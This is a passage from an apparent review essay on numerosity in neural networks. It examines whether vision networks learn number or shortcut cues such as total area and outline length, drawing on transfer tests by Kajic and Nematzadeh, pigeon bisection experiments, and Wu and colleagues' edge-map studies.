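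Each picture contains one object, so for a given shape, the object's scale determines the total area. A network can find the object's colour by comparing the total red, green and blue in the picture. The two cues at the top of the order are therefore the two that a network can get by adding up pixels. However, the number of objects was always one, so the experiment did not test whether networks favour area over number.

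Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of the cues. In theory, a cue's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate this in general, so they instead used the size of the smallest convolutional network that could fit the labels with under 1 per cent error. Colour needed about 1,200 adjustable weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights compute simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one.

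They tested this by taking a network that relied on one cue, disturbing its weights and retraining it. Networks that relied on colour returned to colour even after large disturbances, while networks that relied on other cues drifted towards colour. From most to least robust, the cues were colour, shape, scale and orientation. The account therefore placed colour and orientation correctly but reversed shape and scale.

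The explanation is also somewhat circular. If "simple" means "small networks can learn it", it is not very surprising that larger networks learn simple cues first. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts Hermann and colleagues' terms, availability and predictivity, but notes that availability is much harder to define uniquely. Researchers have measured it, for example, by program length or by how well a linear readout can recover a feature before training. These measures should agree that area is more available than number, because area is a linear function of the pixels and number is not. They may disagree about closer pairs, such as perimeter and number.

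### When a network moves to a harder cue

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the idea that networks are biased towards simple cues. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks used a few low-frequency components of an image (its broad, gradual changes in brightness) although the many high-frequency components predicted the label better. Total area is an extreme case, since the sum of all pixels is the component with frequency zero. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning is spread across the network's layers. Early layers contribute mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing the feature the network should have used.

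The most useful limit on the account comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule's total cost is

$$L + N D,$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D$ is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. A simple rule has a small $L$. A more accurate rule has a small $D$, and with enough examples this outweighs its complexity.

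Suppose a counting rule is always right and takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the area rule. If area gives the right label for 90 per cent of the pictures, it costs 0.47 extra bits per picture, and counting becomes the cheaper rule after about 2,100 pictures. If area is right 99 per cent of the time, this takes about 12,400 pictures. If area is always right, as in the circle pictures, its extra cost is zero and *no* amount of data makes counting worthwhile. (The 1,000 bits are only an example, as nobody has measured this cost for a counting rule.)

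Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, where the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue and its shape was a harder, more reliable one. They also added small watermarks, which were highly predictive but had to be memorised one by one. As they varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks, the training-set size at which the theory predicts a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the size at which the networks' main cue changed. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump. The theory also compares rules that each use separate features, and it is less informative about a network that blends several partly reliable cues.

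*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to give the label, so the easier cue, the digit, never failed. Every network they trained used the digit and ignored the photograph. Larger networks, regularisation and combinations of several networks made no difference. The 2026 paper does obtain networks that use the photograph, with a method that treats the top-ranked components of a network as its most important features. A different method can therefore overcome the bias, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training on such data to do so.

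### From area to number in one layer

If number needs more computation than area, Park and Huber's untrained model suggests the difference is very small, at least for well-separated dots.

The model takes a 200-by-200-pixel image of 5 to 20 white dots. Each centre-surround filter subtracts the brightness around a region from the brightness inside it. The filter's positive and negative weights balance, so an evenly lit area gives zero, and the model sets negative outputs to zero. The filters come in six sizes, from much smaller than a dot to much larger, and the model applies each size at every pixel, which gives 240,000 units.

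Before normalisation, the summed output of the units follows total area, so it rises equally with number and with Size (total area times element area). Small filters respond only to the edges of a large dot, but larger filters respond to the dot as a whole, so larger dots activate more units. Spacing has little effect on the summed output. As dots move apart, small filters respond more because neighbouring dots no longer fall in their surrounds, but large filters respond less because fewer dots fall in their centres, and the two changes cancel.

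The next step is divisive normalisation, which is common in the brain. Writing $D_i$ for the output of unit $i$, the model replaces it with

$$R_i = \frac{D_i^2}{1 + \sum_j \eta_{ij} D_j^2},$$

where the weight $\eta_{ij}$ falls off with the distance between units $i$ and $j$. A unit with very active neighbours therefore ends up with a weaker response.

Divisive normalization, which divides each unit's response by the activity of nearby units, removes most of the effect of size. A larger dot activates more units, but they lie close together and suppress one another, so the total response to one dot levels off as the dot grows. A second dot some distance away adds a response that the first suppresses much less, so the summed response depends mainly on the number of dots. In Park and Huber's regression, the coefficients were 13.68 for number, 1.54 for Size and 0.78 for Spacing.

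Each coefficient is the change in the summed response when that quantity doubles. The coefficient for Size slightly understates the remaining effect of dot area, because doubling the area of every dot quadruples Size. This doubling of dot area raises the response by about 3.1, or 22 per cent of the effect of doubling the number. The model therefore still responds to dot area, but much less than to number.

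### Is such a sum a shortcut?

A shortcut is a rule that fails when the confound is removed, however the rule works internally. The sum of local responses before normalisation is a shortcut because it follows total area. The normalised sum still follows number when dot size and spacing vary independently of number, so for pictures like these it is a legitimate way to estimate number, even though the network never identifies an object.

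Adding up local measurements doesn't in itself prevent a network from computing the number of objects, either, since the formula $n_1 - n_2 + n_4$ is such a sum. The formula requires a response to several white pixels *together*, and Zetzsche and colleagues show that a form of divisive normalisation can approximate this "and" operation.

The model also reproduces some human errors. People underestimate the number of dots by about 5.5 per cent when the dots differ in size, and the model's response fell by 5.9 per cent for the pictures with the most varied dot sizes. It also fell by 6 per cent for irregular arrangements and by 3 per cent for dots grouped in pairs, both of which people underestimate too. This agreement supports it as a model of human estimation, but does not make it useful to someone who needs the right number.

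In *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* (2022), Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues propose a different sum. They split each picture into waves of different widths and orientations and add up their strength, up to a cutoff. At fixed contrast, the total rises roughly as the number to the power 0.47, with little effect from the size, spacing or shape of the objects. In brain scans, the total predicted responses in early visual areas slightly better than number did, while number predicted them better in later areas. Park and Huber object that the cutoff depends on the size and grouping of the dots, so the visual system would need some information about the picture before it could apply the measure. Both proposals still allow number to be estimated without separating the objects.

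Park and Huber's model and Paul and colleagues' measure also have trouble with connected objects. Joining all the dots in pairs with thin lines halves the number of separate objects, but people's estimates fall by up to 20 per cent and the response of Park and Huber's model falls by only 6 per cent. Paul and colleagues' measure is higher for a connected pair than for the same two dots unconnected. When dots are very small and densely packed, the response of Park and Huber's model also depends less on number and somewhat more on size and spacing.

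The model therefore estimates number well only within a limited range, and outside it the estimates can mislead in the same way as a shortcut's. Park and Huber also built the normalisation in by hand. Their result shows that a network needs only one further step to get from area to number, but a network trained on pictures where area already gives every answer gains no accuracy by learning that step.

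## Training on one stimulus set and testing on another

Area is easier for a network to learn than number, but this doesn't prove that any particular network has learned area. A transfer test, in which a network is trained on one stimulus set and tested on another, gives more direct evidence. Kajić and Nematzadeh ran such tests with six stimulus sets and four types of network, and presented the results at the Cognitive Science Society's meeting in Sydney in July 2023. Their networks all started from random weights, so the results apply to networks that had seen only a few hundred simple pictures.

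### The bisection task

The procedure comes from animal research, where it is called the *numerical bisection task*. An animal first learns to give one response to a small number and another, the "many" response, to a large number. The experimenter then presents the numbers in between and records how often the animal responds "many". A graph of the share of "many" responses against the number shown is a *psychometric curve*. In people and animals, this curve is usually S-shaped, staying low for the smallest numbers, rising through the middle and flattening near the top.

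The task was a test for confounds from the start. Meck and Church (1983), in *A Mode Control Model of Counting and Timing Processes*, taught rats to tell a two-cycle, 2-second sound from an eight-cycle, 8-second sound. The rats could have learned the number of cycles or the duration. To test this, they varied the number while holding the duration at an intermediate value, and vice versa. According to *Human nonverbal discrimination of relative and absolute number*, the rats' choices switched near the geometric mean of the trained values (4, for 2 and 8) in both tests. The rats had therefore learned both cues, so evidence for one cue doesn't by itself exclude the other.

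Kajić and Nematzadeh modelled their version on an experiment with pigeons. Emmerton, Lohmann and Niemann (1997), in *Pigeons' serial ordering of numerosity with visual arrays*, trained the birds to peck one key for pictures with 1 or 2 white shapes and another for pictures with 6 or 7. The tests added pictures with 3, 4 and 5 shapes. Pecks on test pictures never earned food, so the birds could not learn the right answers from those pictures.

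In one test, all the pictures had the same total circumference, and in another they had the same total area. Each test had one version with equal circles and another with up to three sizes of circle in a picture. In all four versions, the share of "many" choices rose with the number of circles, although the birds did not reliably distinguish 5, 6 and 7. In the equal-circumference test, seven equal circles had a seventh of the area of a single one, so a bird that had learned to choose "many" for more white would have chosen it more often for one circle than for seven.

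Across all the tests, the pigeons switched from "few" to "many" at about 3.4 items, with a Weber fraction of 0.32. Emmerton and Renner, in *Scalar effects in the visual discrimination of numerosity by pigeons*, also found that pigeons relied mainly on number, and not on brightness or area. (This doesn't mean that the birds counted. The ratio of squared circumference to area would also rise with number in both tests, at least when the circles in a picture are equal.)

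The pigeons' training was more varied than that of any network trained on a single stimulus set. Shapes and sizes varied from picture to picture, and the experimenters changed the brightness with filters and kept replacing old pictures with new ones. Before each test, the birds also had four practice sessions with the new kind of picture, and half of those new pictures brought the usual reward. But practice can't explain all of their success, because in the first of these sessions they did about as well on the new pictures as on familiar ones, with average scores between 86 and 95 per cent.

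### Six stimulus sets and four networks

Kajić and Nematzadeh generated white circles on a black background in six ways:

- *Vary Size* uses radii of 10, 35 and 55 pixels, drawn at random.
- *Constant Size* uses a radius of 20 pixels throughout.
- *Constant Area* keeps the total white area the same for every number.
- *Constant Area (contour)* follows the same rule but shows only the outlines of the circles.
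- *Constant Circumference* keeps the total circumference the same for every number.
- *Constant Circumference (contour)* again shows only the outlines.

At one point they write that the Constant Size condition controls for total area, but they mean Constant Area. They added that set because the white area in Constant Size increases with the number of objects.

They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50, 25.6 million weights), a vision transformer (ViT-B, 86 million), a small Swin transformer (Swin-T, 29 million) and, as a simple baseline, a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 256 units.

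Each network learned from 400 pictures from one stimulus set, with 100 pictures each for 1, 2, 6 and 7 objects. Training ran for 5,000 steps of 16 pictures, so a network saw each picture about 200 times. Kajić and Nematzadeh chose the training settings so that the networks labelled nearly all their training pictures correctly. They trained every combination of network and stimulus set from ten random starting points, which makes 240 networks. The test pictures were new and included pictures of 3, 4 and 5 objects.

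### Errors on the same kind of picture

The first experiment was an in-distribution test. The table gives the percentage of new pictures with 1, 2, 6 or 7 circles that the networks labelled wrongly, averaged over the ten starting points. Guessing would mislabel 50 per cent of them.

| Training and test set | Swin | ResNet | ViT | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary Size | 0.4 | 3.3 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
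| Constant Size | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Constant Area | 0.1 | 0.9 | 20.1 | 5.1 |
| Constant Area (contour) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10.4 | 36.6 |
| Constant Circumference | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 27.6 |
| Constant Circumference (contour) | 6.8 | 9.3 | 37.9 | 37.9 |

Swin and ResNet made few errors on most sets. Both networks start by combining nearby pixels, and Kajić and Nematzadeh conclude that this built-in bias toward local structure helps. The vision transformer, which has much less of this bias, made more errors than either on every set, and on Constant Area it did worse than even the far simpler perceptron.

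The Constant Size row is surprising because the vision transformer and the perceptron got about 18 per cent of the pictures wrong, even though a threshold on the number of white pixels would label every one correctly. Both networks had fitted their training pictures almost perfectly, so they had probably memorised some of them. A single linear unit can represent the area rule, but a larger network evidently won't always learn it from 400 pictures. The perceptron even did better on Constant Area, where the white area is useless, than on Constant Size, where it is a perfect cue, so not every network in the study can have measured area well.

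The Vary Size row contains some evidence that Swin used more than area. If the program picks each circle's radius independently and the circles don't overlap, the best possible threshold on white area, about 13,500 pixels, mislabels roughly 5 per cent of the pictures. For example, two large circles can have more white area than six small ones. Swin mislabelled only 0.4 per cent, so total area alone can't explain its answers. ResNet mislabelled 3.3 per cent, which is too close to 5 to tell whether it also used more than area, because overlapping circles would change the estimate slightly.

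All four networks did worst on Constant Circumference (contour). If the outlines have a fixed thickness, the number of white pixels in each picture is the total circumference times that thickness, which is the same for every number of circles. A network therefore can't use total area or total circumference to tell the number. It could still use the size of the circles, since one large ring means "few" and seven small ones mean "many", but this seems to have been harder to learn from thin lines.

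Kajić and Nematzadeh also plotted psychometric curves that included the untrained numbers. Of the 24 average curves (four networks on six sets), 20 rose with number and 4 were flat. Many of the rising curves looked like those of animals. Like pigeons, Swin and ResNet were worse at telling apart larger numbers, such as 5 and 6, than smaller ones.

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence that a network has a sense of number when the test pictures are the same kind as the training pictures. A network that measured area with some error would produce a curve of the same shape on Constant Size pictures.

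### Errors on other kinds of picture

In the second experiment, Kajić and Nematzadeh tested each network on the stimulus sets it had not trained on. They treat this as the test of whether a network has learned number, since a rule based on number should work equally well for all six sets. Most networks transferred poorly, including Swin and ResNet. Training on Constant Circumference gave the worst results and training on Vary Size gave the best, although some tests still failed after training on Vary Size.

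Kajić and Nematzadeh describe three kinds of failure:

- *All-or-none* responses, where the network gives the same label to every picture, whatever the number. All four types of network did this, most noticeably after training on Constant Circumference.
- *Flatter curves*, where "many" responses rise only slightly with number because the network often confuses the two labels. This was mainly a problem for the perceptron and, to a lesser extent, the vision transformer.
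- *Inverted curves*, where the network labels small numbers "many" and large numbers "few". All four types of network did this after training on Constant Circumference.

The inverted curves are the most informative result. Unlike erratic responses to unfamiliar pictures, an inverted curve means that the network still responds to a quantity that varies with number, but the relationship is reversed in the test pictures. Kajić and Nematzadeh suggest that this quantity is total white area, which falls as the number rises in Constant Circumference pictures, but they did not test this separately.

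### What an area rule would do

The fixed-circumference pictures tabulated earlier, which have a total circumference of 440 pixels, fit the conjecture well. One circle has a white area of 15,394 pixels, two have 7,697, six have 2,566 and seven have 2,199. A network could label all four numbers correctly by learning to answer "many" whenever there are fewer than 5,000 white pixels. This calculation is not from Kajić and Nematzadeh, who don't give the circumference they held constant.

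The next table applies this rule to circles of a fixed radius, first 20 pixels and then 10.

| Number of circles | White area, radius 20 | Answer | White area, radius 10 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,257 | many | 314 | many |
| 2 | 2,513 | many | 628 | many |
| 3 | 3,770 | many | 942 | many |
| 4 | 5,027 | few | 1,257 | many |
| 5 | 6,283 | few | 1,571 | many |
| 6 | 7,540 | few | 1,885 | many |
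| 7 | 8,796 | few | 2,199 | many |

When the test circles have a radius of 20, the curve is inverted. At a radius of 10, every picture has fewer than 5,000 white pixels, so the rule always outputs "many". Changing only the size of the test circles therefore changes the curve from inverted to all-or-none.

The exact threshold hardly matters, because any value between 2,566 and 7,697 fits the training pictures and gives an inverted curve for radius 20. The answer for that radius changes when the count goes from two to three circles at the low end of this range, and from six to seven at the high end. For radius 10, the answer is "many" at every threshold in the range.

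A rule based on the size of each circle also fits the training pictures. Their radii are 70 pixels for one circle, 35 for two, 11.7 for six and 10 for seven, so a network could answer "many" whenever the radius is below about 23. This rule answers "many" for every picture in both the radius 20 and radius 10 sets, because the radius is constant within each set. A threshold below 20 would change every answer for radius 20 to "few", but the curve would still be flat.

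This also makes flat curves harder to interpret. Kajić and Nematzadeh plot averages over ten networks. If some of the ten had size thresholds just above 20 and others just below, each network would give all-or-none responses to the radius-20 pictures, but the average curve would be flat at an intermediate height, as if every network were guessing.

The rules make different predictions for other test sets too. In the table below, the Constant Area pictures have a total of 2,199 white pixels, as before, and the size rule uses the largest circle in the picture.

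| Test set | Number rule | Area rule | Size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 20 | rises | inverted | all-or-none |
| Fixed radius of 10 | rises | all "many" | all "many" |
| Vary Size | rises | inverted | inverted |
| Constant Area | rises | all "many" | rises |

The Vary Size row again assumes that the program draws each circle's radius separately. Under the area rule, the share of "many" answers would then fall from 67 per cent for one circle to 33 per cent for two and to less than 1 per cent for five or more. Under the size rule, it would fall from 33 per cent for one circle to 11 per cent for two and then towards zero, because a picture with more circles is more likely to include a large one.

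It therefore matters which test sets produced the inverted curves, but Kajić and Nematzadeh do not name them in their text. An inverted curve on Constant Size would rule out element size as the only cue, because element size never changes in that set. An inverted curve on Vary Size would fit either area or the size of the largest circle, and one on Constant Area would count against both of those explanations. In any of these cases, the network could not have been responding to number alone. It also could not have been responding to total circumference alone, because that was the same in all the training pictures and so gave no information about the correct label.

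Even an inverted curve on Constant Size would not prove that the network measures the total white area. It might instead respond to the brightest region after blurring, since several circles are more likely to lie close together when there are more of them. Testing several fixed radii would help separate these possibilities. If the network measures total area with a threshold of 5,000 pixels, its answers should switch at about four circles for a radius of 20 and between two and three circles for a radius of 25. For a radius of 15, they should not switch between one and seven circles.

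The area rule can also explain why all-or-none responses were so common after training on Constant Circumference. With lines 2 pixels thick, the outlines of the fixed-area circles tabulated earlier contain only about 330 to 880 white pixels, so little white that the rule would label all of them "many".

A change of stimulus set alters several things at once. Going from Constant Circumference to Constant Size changes the typical radius, the total amount of white, and how area varies with number. Replacing filled circles with outlines changes almost every local feature. An all-or-none response could mean that a cue has moved beyond the network's threshold, or that the network can't process the new pictures properly. The 400 training pictures are also a small set for networks with tens of millions of weights, and Kajić and Nematzadeh name the limited data as one possible reason for the poor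 transfer.

They also looked at how the networks represented the pictures internally. One Swin network trained on Constant Area labelled Constant Size pictures badly, but its internal representations of them formed clusters by number, roughly in order. They suggest that the network might hold information about number that its final decision doesn't use. This is possible, but area is proportional to number in Constant Size pictures, so clusters in order of number are also in order of area.

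### Training on several sets at once

Kajić and Nematzadeh then made the transfer test easier by training each network on five of the six sets and testing it on the sixth. More of the curves took the expected S-shape, especially for ResNet and Swin.

The networks now had 500 training pictures for each number instead of 100, so the improvement could come from the quantity of data as well as its variety. More pictures from a single confounded set could reduce memorisation, but they could not train a network to stop using area. Mixing the sets can do this because no single relation between area and number holds in all of them. Variety is therefore the more likely reason for any improvement where networks had relied on area.

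The networks still failed when the sixth set was Constant Circumference (contour). One possible reason is that the amount of white and the length of the edges are the same in every picture in this set, whereas at least one of them changes with number in each of the other five. Any rule that uses only these two quantities, however it combines them, must therefore give the same answer for every picture in the sixth set. A network could use such a rule to succeed on all five training sets and then fail on the sixth.

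That is what happened, but it does not prove that the networks used such a mixture. Networks trained on Constant Circumference (contour) itself also made more errors on it than on any other set, so the pictures may simply be difficult. Swin's error rate after this training was only 6.8 per cent, so it at least could extract something useful from them.

Because the pigeons' training was varied, it is fairer to compare them with these networks than with networks trained on a single set. The pigeons also learned from fewer pictures, about 150 different ones during the main training. But they had been using their eyes since they hatched, and evolution may have prepared them to notice number. Kajić and Nematzadeh make a similar point about animals in general, and propose testing whether networks transfer better after *pretraining*, which means first learning from a larger and more varied collection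 of images.

### Other transfer tests

Poor transfer had been found before 2023. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) trained a network to output the number of objects in an image and found that it was less accurate when the objects in the test images differed in size from those in training. It remained very accurate for 1, 2 and 4, so the problem mainly affected larger numbers.

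A later experiment had better results. Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), trained convolutional networks on pictures of everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts. The networks had to choose the number of objects from 16 options, the largest of which was 30. Training pictures with more objects showed them at a smaller size, so the total area they covered stayed about the same. One test set used the same objects but did not adjust their size to their number, and another used ten new objects.

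Brandes and colleagues scored the networks with the F1 measure, which is 1 for perfect classification and would be about 0.06 for guessing among 16 equally common numbers. Networks trained only on number scored 0.64 on pictures like those in training and an average of about 0.54 on the two transfer sets. The unseen objects caused the larger drop. When the researchers compared scores for each number separately, the change in object size made a reliable difference only for pictures with two objects.

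In the training pictures, the size of the objects was a good cue to their number. A network that relied on size alone should have done very badly on the set where size no longer depended on number, but these networks did not. Total outline length can't easily explain the result either. It grows as the square root of the number of objects in the training pictures, but in direct proportion to the number when object size is constant. If the two scales agree for 4 objects, then 16 objects of constant size have as much outline as 64 objects in the training pictures. A network that measured outlines would give badly wrong numbers but might still put the pictures in the right order, so a transfer test that asks for an exact number is stricter than one that asks for "few" or "many".

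These networks may have transferred better than those of Kajić and Nematzadeh because the objects had random colours and appeared on random grey backgrounds, which made brightness a poor guide to covered area. The objects also varied somewhat in size within a picture, which may also have helped. But the experiment did not change these features one at a time, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Its training set also kept area constant, so it doesn't show how a network trained on a strong area cue would transfer.

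Some experiments use a weaker test, in which only part of the system has to transfer. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) studies a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. To test it on item sizes that were not in its training data, the researchers kept its weights fixed but used the new pictures to retrain the linear step that turns its internal activity into an estimate of number. A good score therefore shows that the activity still contains usable information about number, but not that a linear step trained on the old pictures would work on the new ones.

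Experiments with pretrained networks give mixed results. *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)* (2026) trains a small network to count objects using the internal features of a ResNet-50 that was trained to classify photographs and whose weights are kept fixed. In one task, the small network counted hexagons among squares. With features from the third of the ResNet's four stages, its average error was 0.78 objects when the objects were spread evenly in both the training and test pictures. The error rose to 1.03 when only the test pictures concentrated the objects near the centre, and to 1.09 when only the training pictures did. These increases are modest, but only the positions of the objects differed between training and testing, and any link between number and area stayed the same.

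The same work shows that a network can count objects in easy pictures even from untrained features. Using features from vision transformers with random weights, the small network counted equal discs of radius 50 with an average error of less than 0.1. When all the discs are large and the same size, the network can count them from any measure of white area that survives the random layers.

Pretraining may make little difference to simple comparisons of number. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on a network's activity to choose the picture with more dots. It was right 84.5 per cent of the time with an untrained network and 85.4 per cent with a pretrained one. Pretraining helped more when the classifier had to choose the picture with a higher proportion of white dots but fewer of them, raising accuracy from 49.9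 to 60.6 per cent. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026), a study of robots that learn number, starting from pretrained weights made vision-only models substantially worse at counting.

*Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2025) and *Does Language Stabilize Quantity Representations in Vision Transformers?* (Rivière, Jones and colleagues) also report that pretrained networks respond to number when area is held constant or controlled for statistically. Both studies compare the networks' internal representations of different pictures, so neither tests whether a learned decision rule transfers. None of these experiments with pretrained networks trains on one of Kajić and Nematzadeh's six sets and tests on the other five, so they don't show whether pretraining would prevent the inverted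 curves or whether a pretrained network would also rely on area when the training pictures allow it.

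## Training with the area cue removed

One way to try to stop a network from relying on area is to train it on pictures in which total area carries no information about number. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2019) did this in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, but their network still made large errors when the objects changed shape or colour.

### Circles with area independent of number

The training pictures show one to six white circles of random sizes on a black background, and the number of circles is statistically independent of their total area. The network has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It chooses among six labels, so random guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. On new pictures of the same kind, it made almost no errors.

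This design removes total area as a cue, but pictures with more circles still have smaller circles and a longer total circumference on average. A network could do well on these pictures by combining such cues.

Wu and colleagues then tested the network on five other kinds of picture. The table gives its overall accuracy and its average answer for each true number, calculated from the reported shares of each answer.

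| Test pictures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, sizes changed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 0.86 |
| Squares | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0.76 |
| Triangles | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 0.45 |
| Black circles on white | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.42 |
| White rings | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

(The average for four triangles leaves out 2.7 per cent of the answers, which are missing from the published shares.)

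The network overestimated the number of squares, triangles and rings, least for squares and most for rings. It underestimated the number of circles when their sizes were changed, and swapping the colours moved its answers towards the middle of the range.

Accuracy for six objects is misleading because the network can't answer "seven". It correctly labelled 93 per cent of the pictures of six triangles, but only 29 per cent of the pictures of four. Alam, Raff and Oates (2023) repeated these tests on the original images, and warn in *Towards Generalization in Subitizing with Neuro-Symbolic Loss using Holographic Reduced Representations* that such scores come from consistent overcounting.

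### Could outlines explain the errors?

The ratio of squared total perimeter to total area, $C^2/(4\pi A)$, equals the number of objects when they are equal circles. For equal squares it is 1.27 times the number, for equal equilateral triangles 1.65 times, and for equal rings with a hole 90 per cent as wide as the ring, 19 times. A network that relied on something like this ratio would overestimate the number of all three shapes, triangles more than squares and thin rings most of all, as this network did. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

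The ratio doesn't depend on an object's size, but other cues do, so the case for it depends on how the test shapes were scaled. Suppose first that each square or triangle has the same area as the circle it replaces. Its outline is then 13 per cent longer for a square and 29 per cent longer for a triangle. If the shapes instead fit inside the circles with their corners on the outline, they have *shorter* outlines than the circles, by 10 and 17 per cent, and their areas are smaller by 36 and 59 per cent. The possible rules make these predictions:

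| Rule | Same area as the circles | Fitted inside the circles |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter² / area | overestimates, more for triangles | overestimates, more for triangles |
| Total perimeter | overestimates, more for triangles | underestimates, more for triangles |
| Area of one object | no error | overestimates, more for triangles |

Only the ratio predicts the observed direction under both scalings, but for each scaling one of the simpler cues predicts it too.

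The ratio predicts the size of the errors less well. If each triangle looks like 1.65 circles, the network should answer 1.65 for one triangle, 3.3 for two and 5.0 for three, but its answers averaged 1.7, 2.5 and 3.6. The predicted error grows in proportion to the number of triangles, while the network's average error stayed between about 0.5 and 0.7 for one to five triangles. The ratio's prediction for rings is much too high if the rings are thin. A network that counted separate outlines would answer two for one ring, four for two and six for three, which is closer to the observed 2.3, 3.6 and 4.5 but still too high for three rings.

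The ratio of outline length to area can't explain the errors with swapped colours either. Changing white circles on black to black circles on white leaves the outlines unchanged. A network that measured outlines regardless of which side was white, and compared them with the area they enclose, would therefore make no new errors. A network that used the white area instead would get far too small a ratio, because most of the picture is now white. Neither prediction matches the actual answers, which are too high for one or two circles and too low for five or six. The network may extract less information from pictures with reversed contrast.

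The explanation for the errors on circles of changed size depends on how the sizes changed, and the descriptions differ. Wu and colleagues write that the sizes varied 50 per cent more than in training, while Alam and colleagues write that the radii were 50 per cent larger. More variation would lead a network using the ratio to undercount, because the ratio falls when the circles in a picture become less equal in size. For example, if the standard deviation of the radii rose from 30 to 45 per cent of their mean, the ratio would fall by about 9 per cent and six circles would look like 5.4, close to the observed average of 5.5. If all the circles grew by the same proportion, the ratio would stay the same, and the undercounts would suggest that the network made some use of element size. It can't have relied on element size alone, because the area of each circle would have more than doubled and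 six circles would have looked like fewer than three.

### Edge maps with matched outline length

Wu and colleagues next tried to help the network by changing the pictures. They generated circles and polygons of many shapes and sizes, some filled and some outlined, in both colour arrangements. They converted every picture to an *edge map*, which shows only the boundaries of the objects. Edge maps look the same whether the object was white or black, so the network no longer had to learn to ignore this difference. To stop it from using total outline length, Wu and colleagues also scaled the objects so that the number of boundary pixels had nearly the same distribution for each number of objects.

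The retrained network labelled about 94 per cent of new edge maps correctly, with most of its errors on five and six. But its answers still changed when Wu and colleagues enlarged or reduced the objects by 50 per cent:

| Change to the objects | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged by 50 per cent | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Reduced by 50 per cent | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

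Wu and colleagues conclude that the network had linked number to outline length per object. If the total outline length averages the same for one object as for six, each of the six must have a shorter outline, so short outlines indicate a large number. Enlarging the objects makes the network underestimate their number, and shrinking them makes it overestimate.

This explanation accounts for the direction of the errors but predicts larger ones. If the network used only outline length per object, it would divide the number by 1.5 when the objects grew by half, giving two for three objects and four for six. Its actual averages were 2.5 and 4.9, about halfway between the true numbers and these predictions. The network therefore seems to have combined outline length with other information, possibly including number itself.

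Wu and colleagues call the problem a dilemma because the total number of boundary pixels and the average number per object can't both be independent of the number of objects. The same is true of total area and area per object. They infer that no choice of training pictures can force a network to discover connected components.

Varying the objects' sizes much more would make area and circumference each a poor predictor of number on its own, although a rule that combined the two would still work. The enlarged and reduced objects would also resemble the training pictures, so success on them would be less informative.

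### A network that erodes shapes

Wu and colleagues built a convolutional network by hand to show that such networks can do the task in principle. It uses six templates, each covering a 3-by-3 block of pixels, with 54 weights in all. When a white pixel's surroundings match a template, the network can remove that pixel without splitting the object or erasing it. The network repeatedly applies the templates, and copies rotated by 180 degrees, until no pixel matches. Every object without holes has then shrunk to a single pixel, whatever its original size and shape, so the number of white pixels equals the number of objects.

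This method fails on objects with holes, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so it would fail their own ring test. It would also fail on black circles on white unless someone inverted the colours first, because the only white object in such a picture is the background, which has holes where the circles are. The trained network's failures on these two tests are therefore weaker evidence of a special defect in learning than its failures on triangles.

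Training did not reach the hand-built solution. When Wu and colleagues trained a network with the same structure from random weights, the loss went up and down without lasting improvement. When they started close to the working weights, training moved the network further from those weights. They attribute this to sudden jumps in the loss near the solution, where a small change in a weight can alter which pixels the network removes. Training normally needs a loss that changes smoothly.

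Wu and colleagues had more success after dividing the task into steps. One subnetwork learned to remove a single layer of boundary pixels. Applying it repeatedly reduced each object to a point, and another part of the network learned to count the points. The researchers report that the combined network generalises to different sizes and shapes. But they chose the steps, so the network did not have to learn that number depends on connected objects.

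### Larger numbers and other networks

Wu and colleagues tested at most six objects and used one type of network, plus a version with residual blocks that generalised no better. Zhang and Wu extended the work to 16 labels (1, 2 and then every even number up to 30) in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers on 9,600 pictures, split equally into three sets. The first set showed dots of random size and spacing, the second kept total area and density constant, and the third used various shapes with a constant convex hull. No single relation between area and number held across all three sets.

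The network labelled 95.6 per cent of new pictures from these sets correctly. When the size of the objects varied 50 per cent more than in training, its accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent. Most answers were still close to the true number, so the network's output still depended partly on number.

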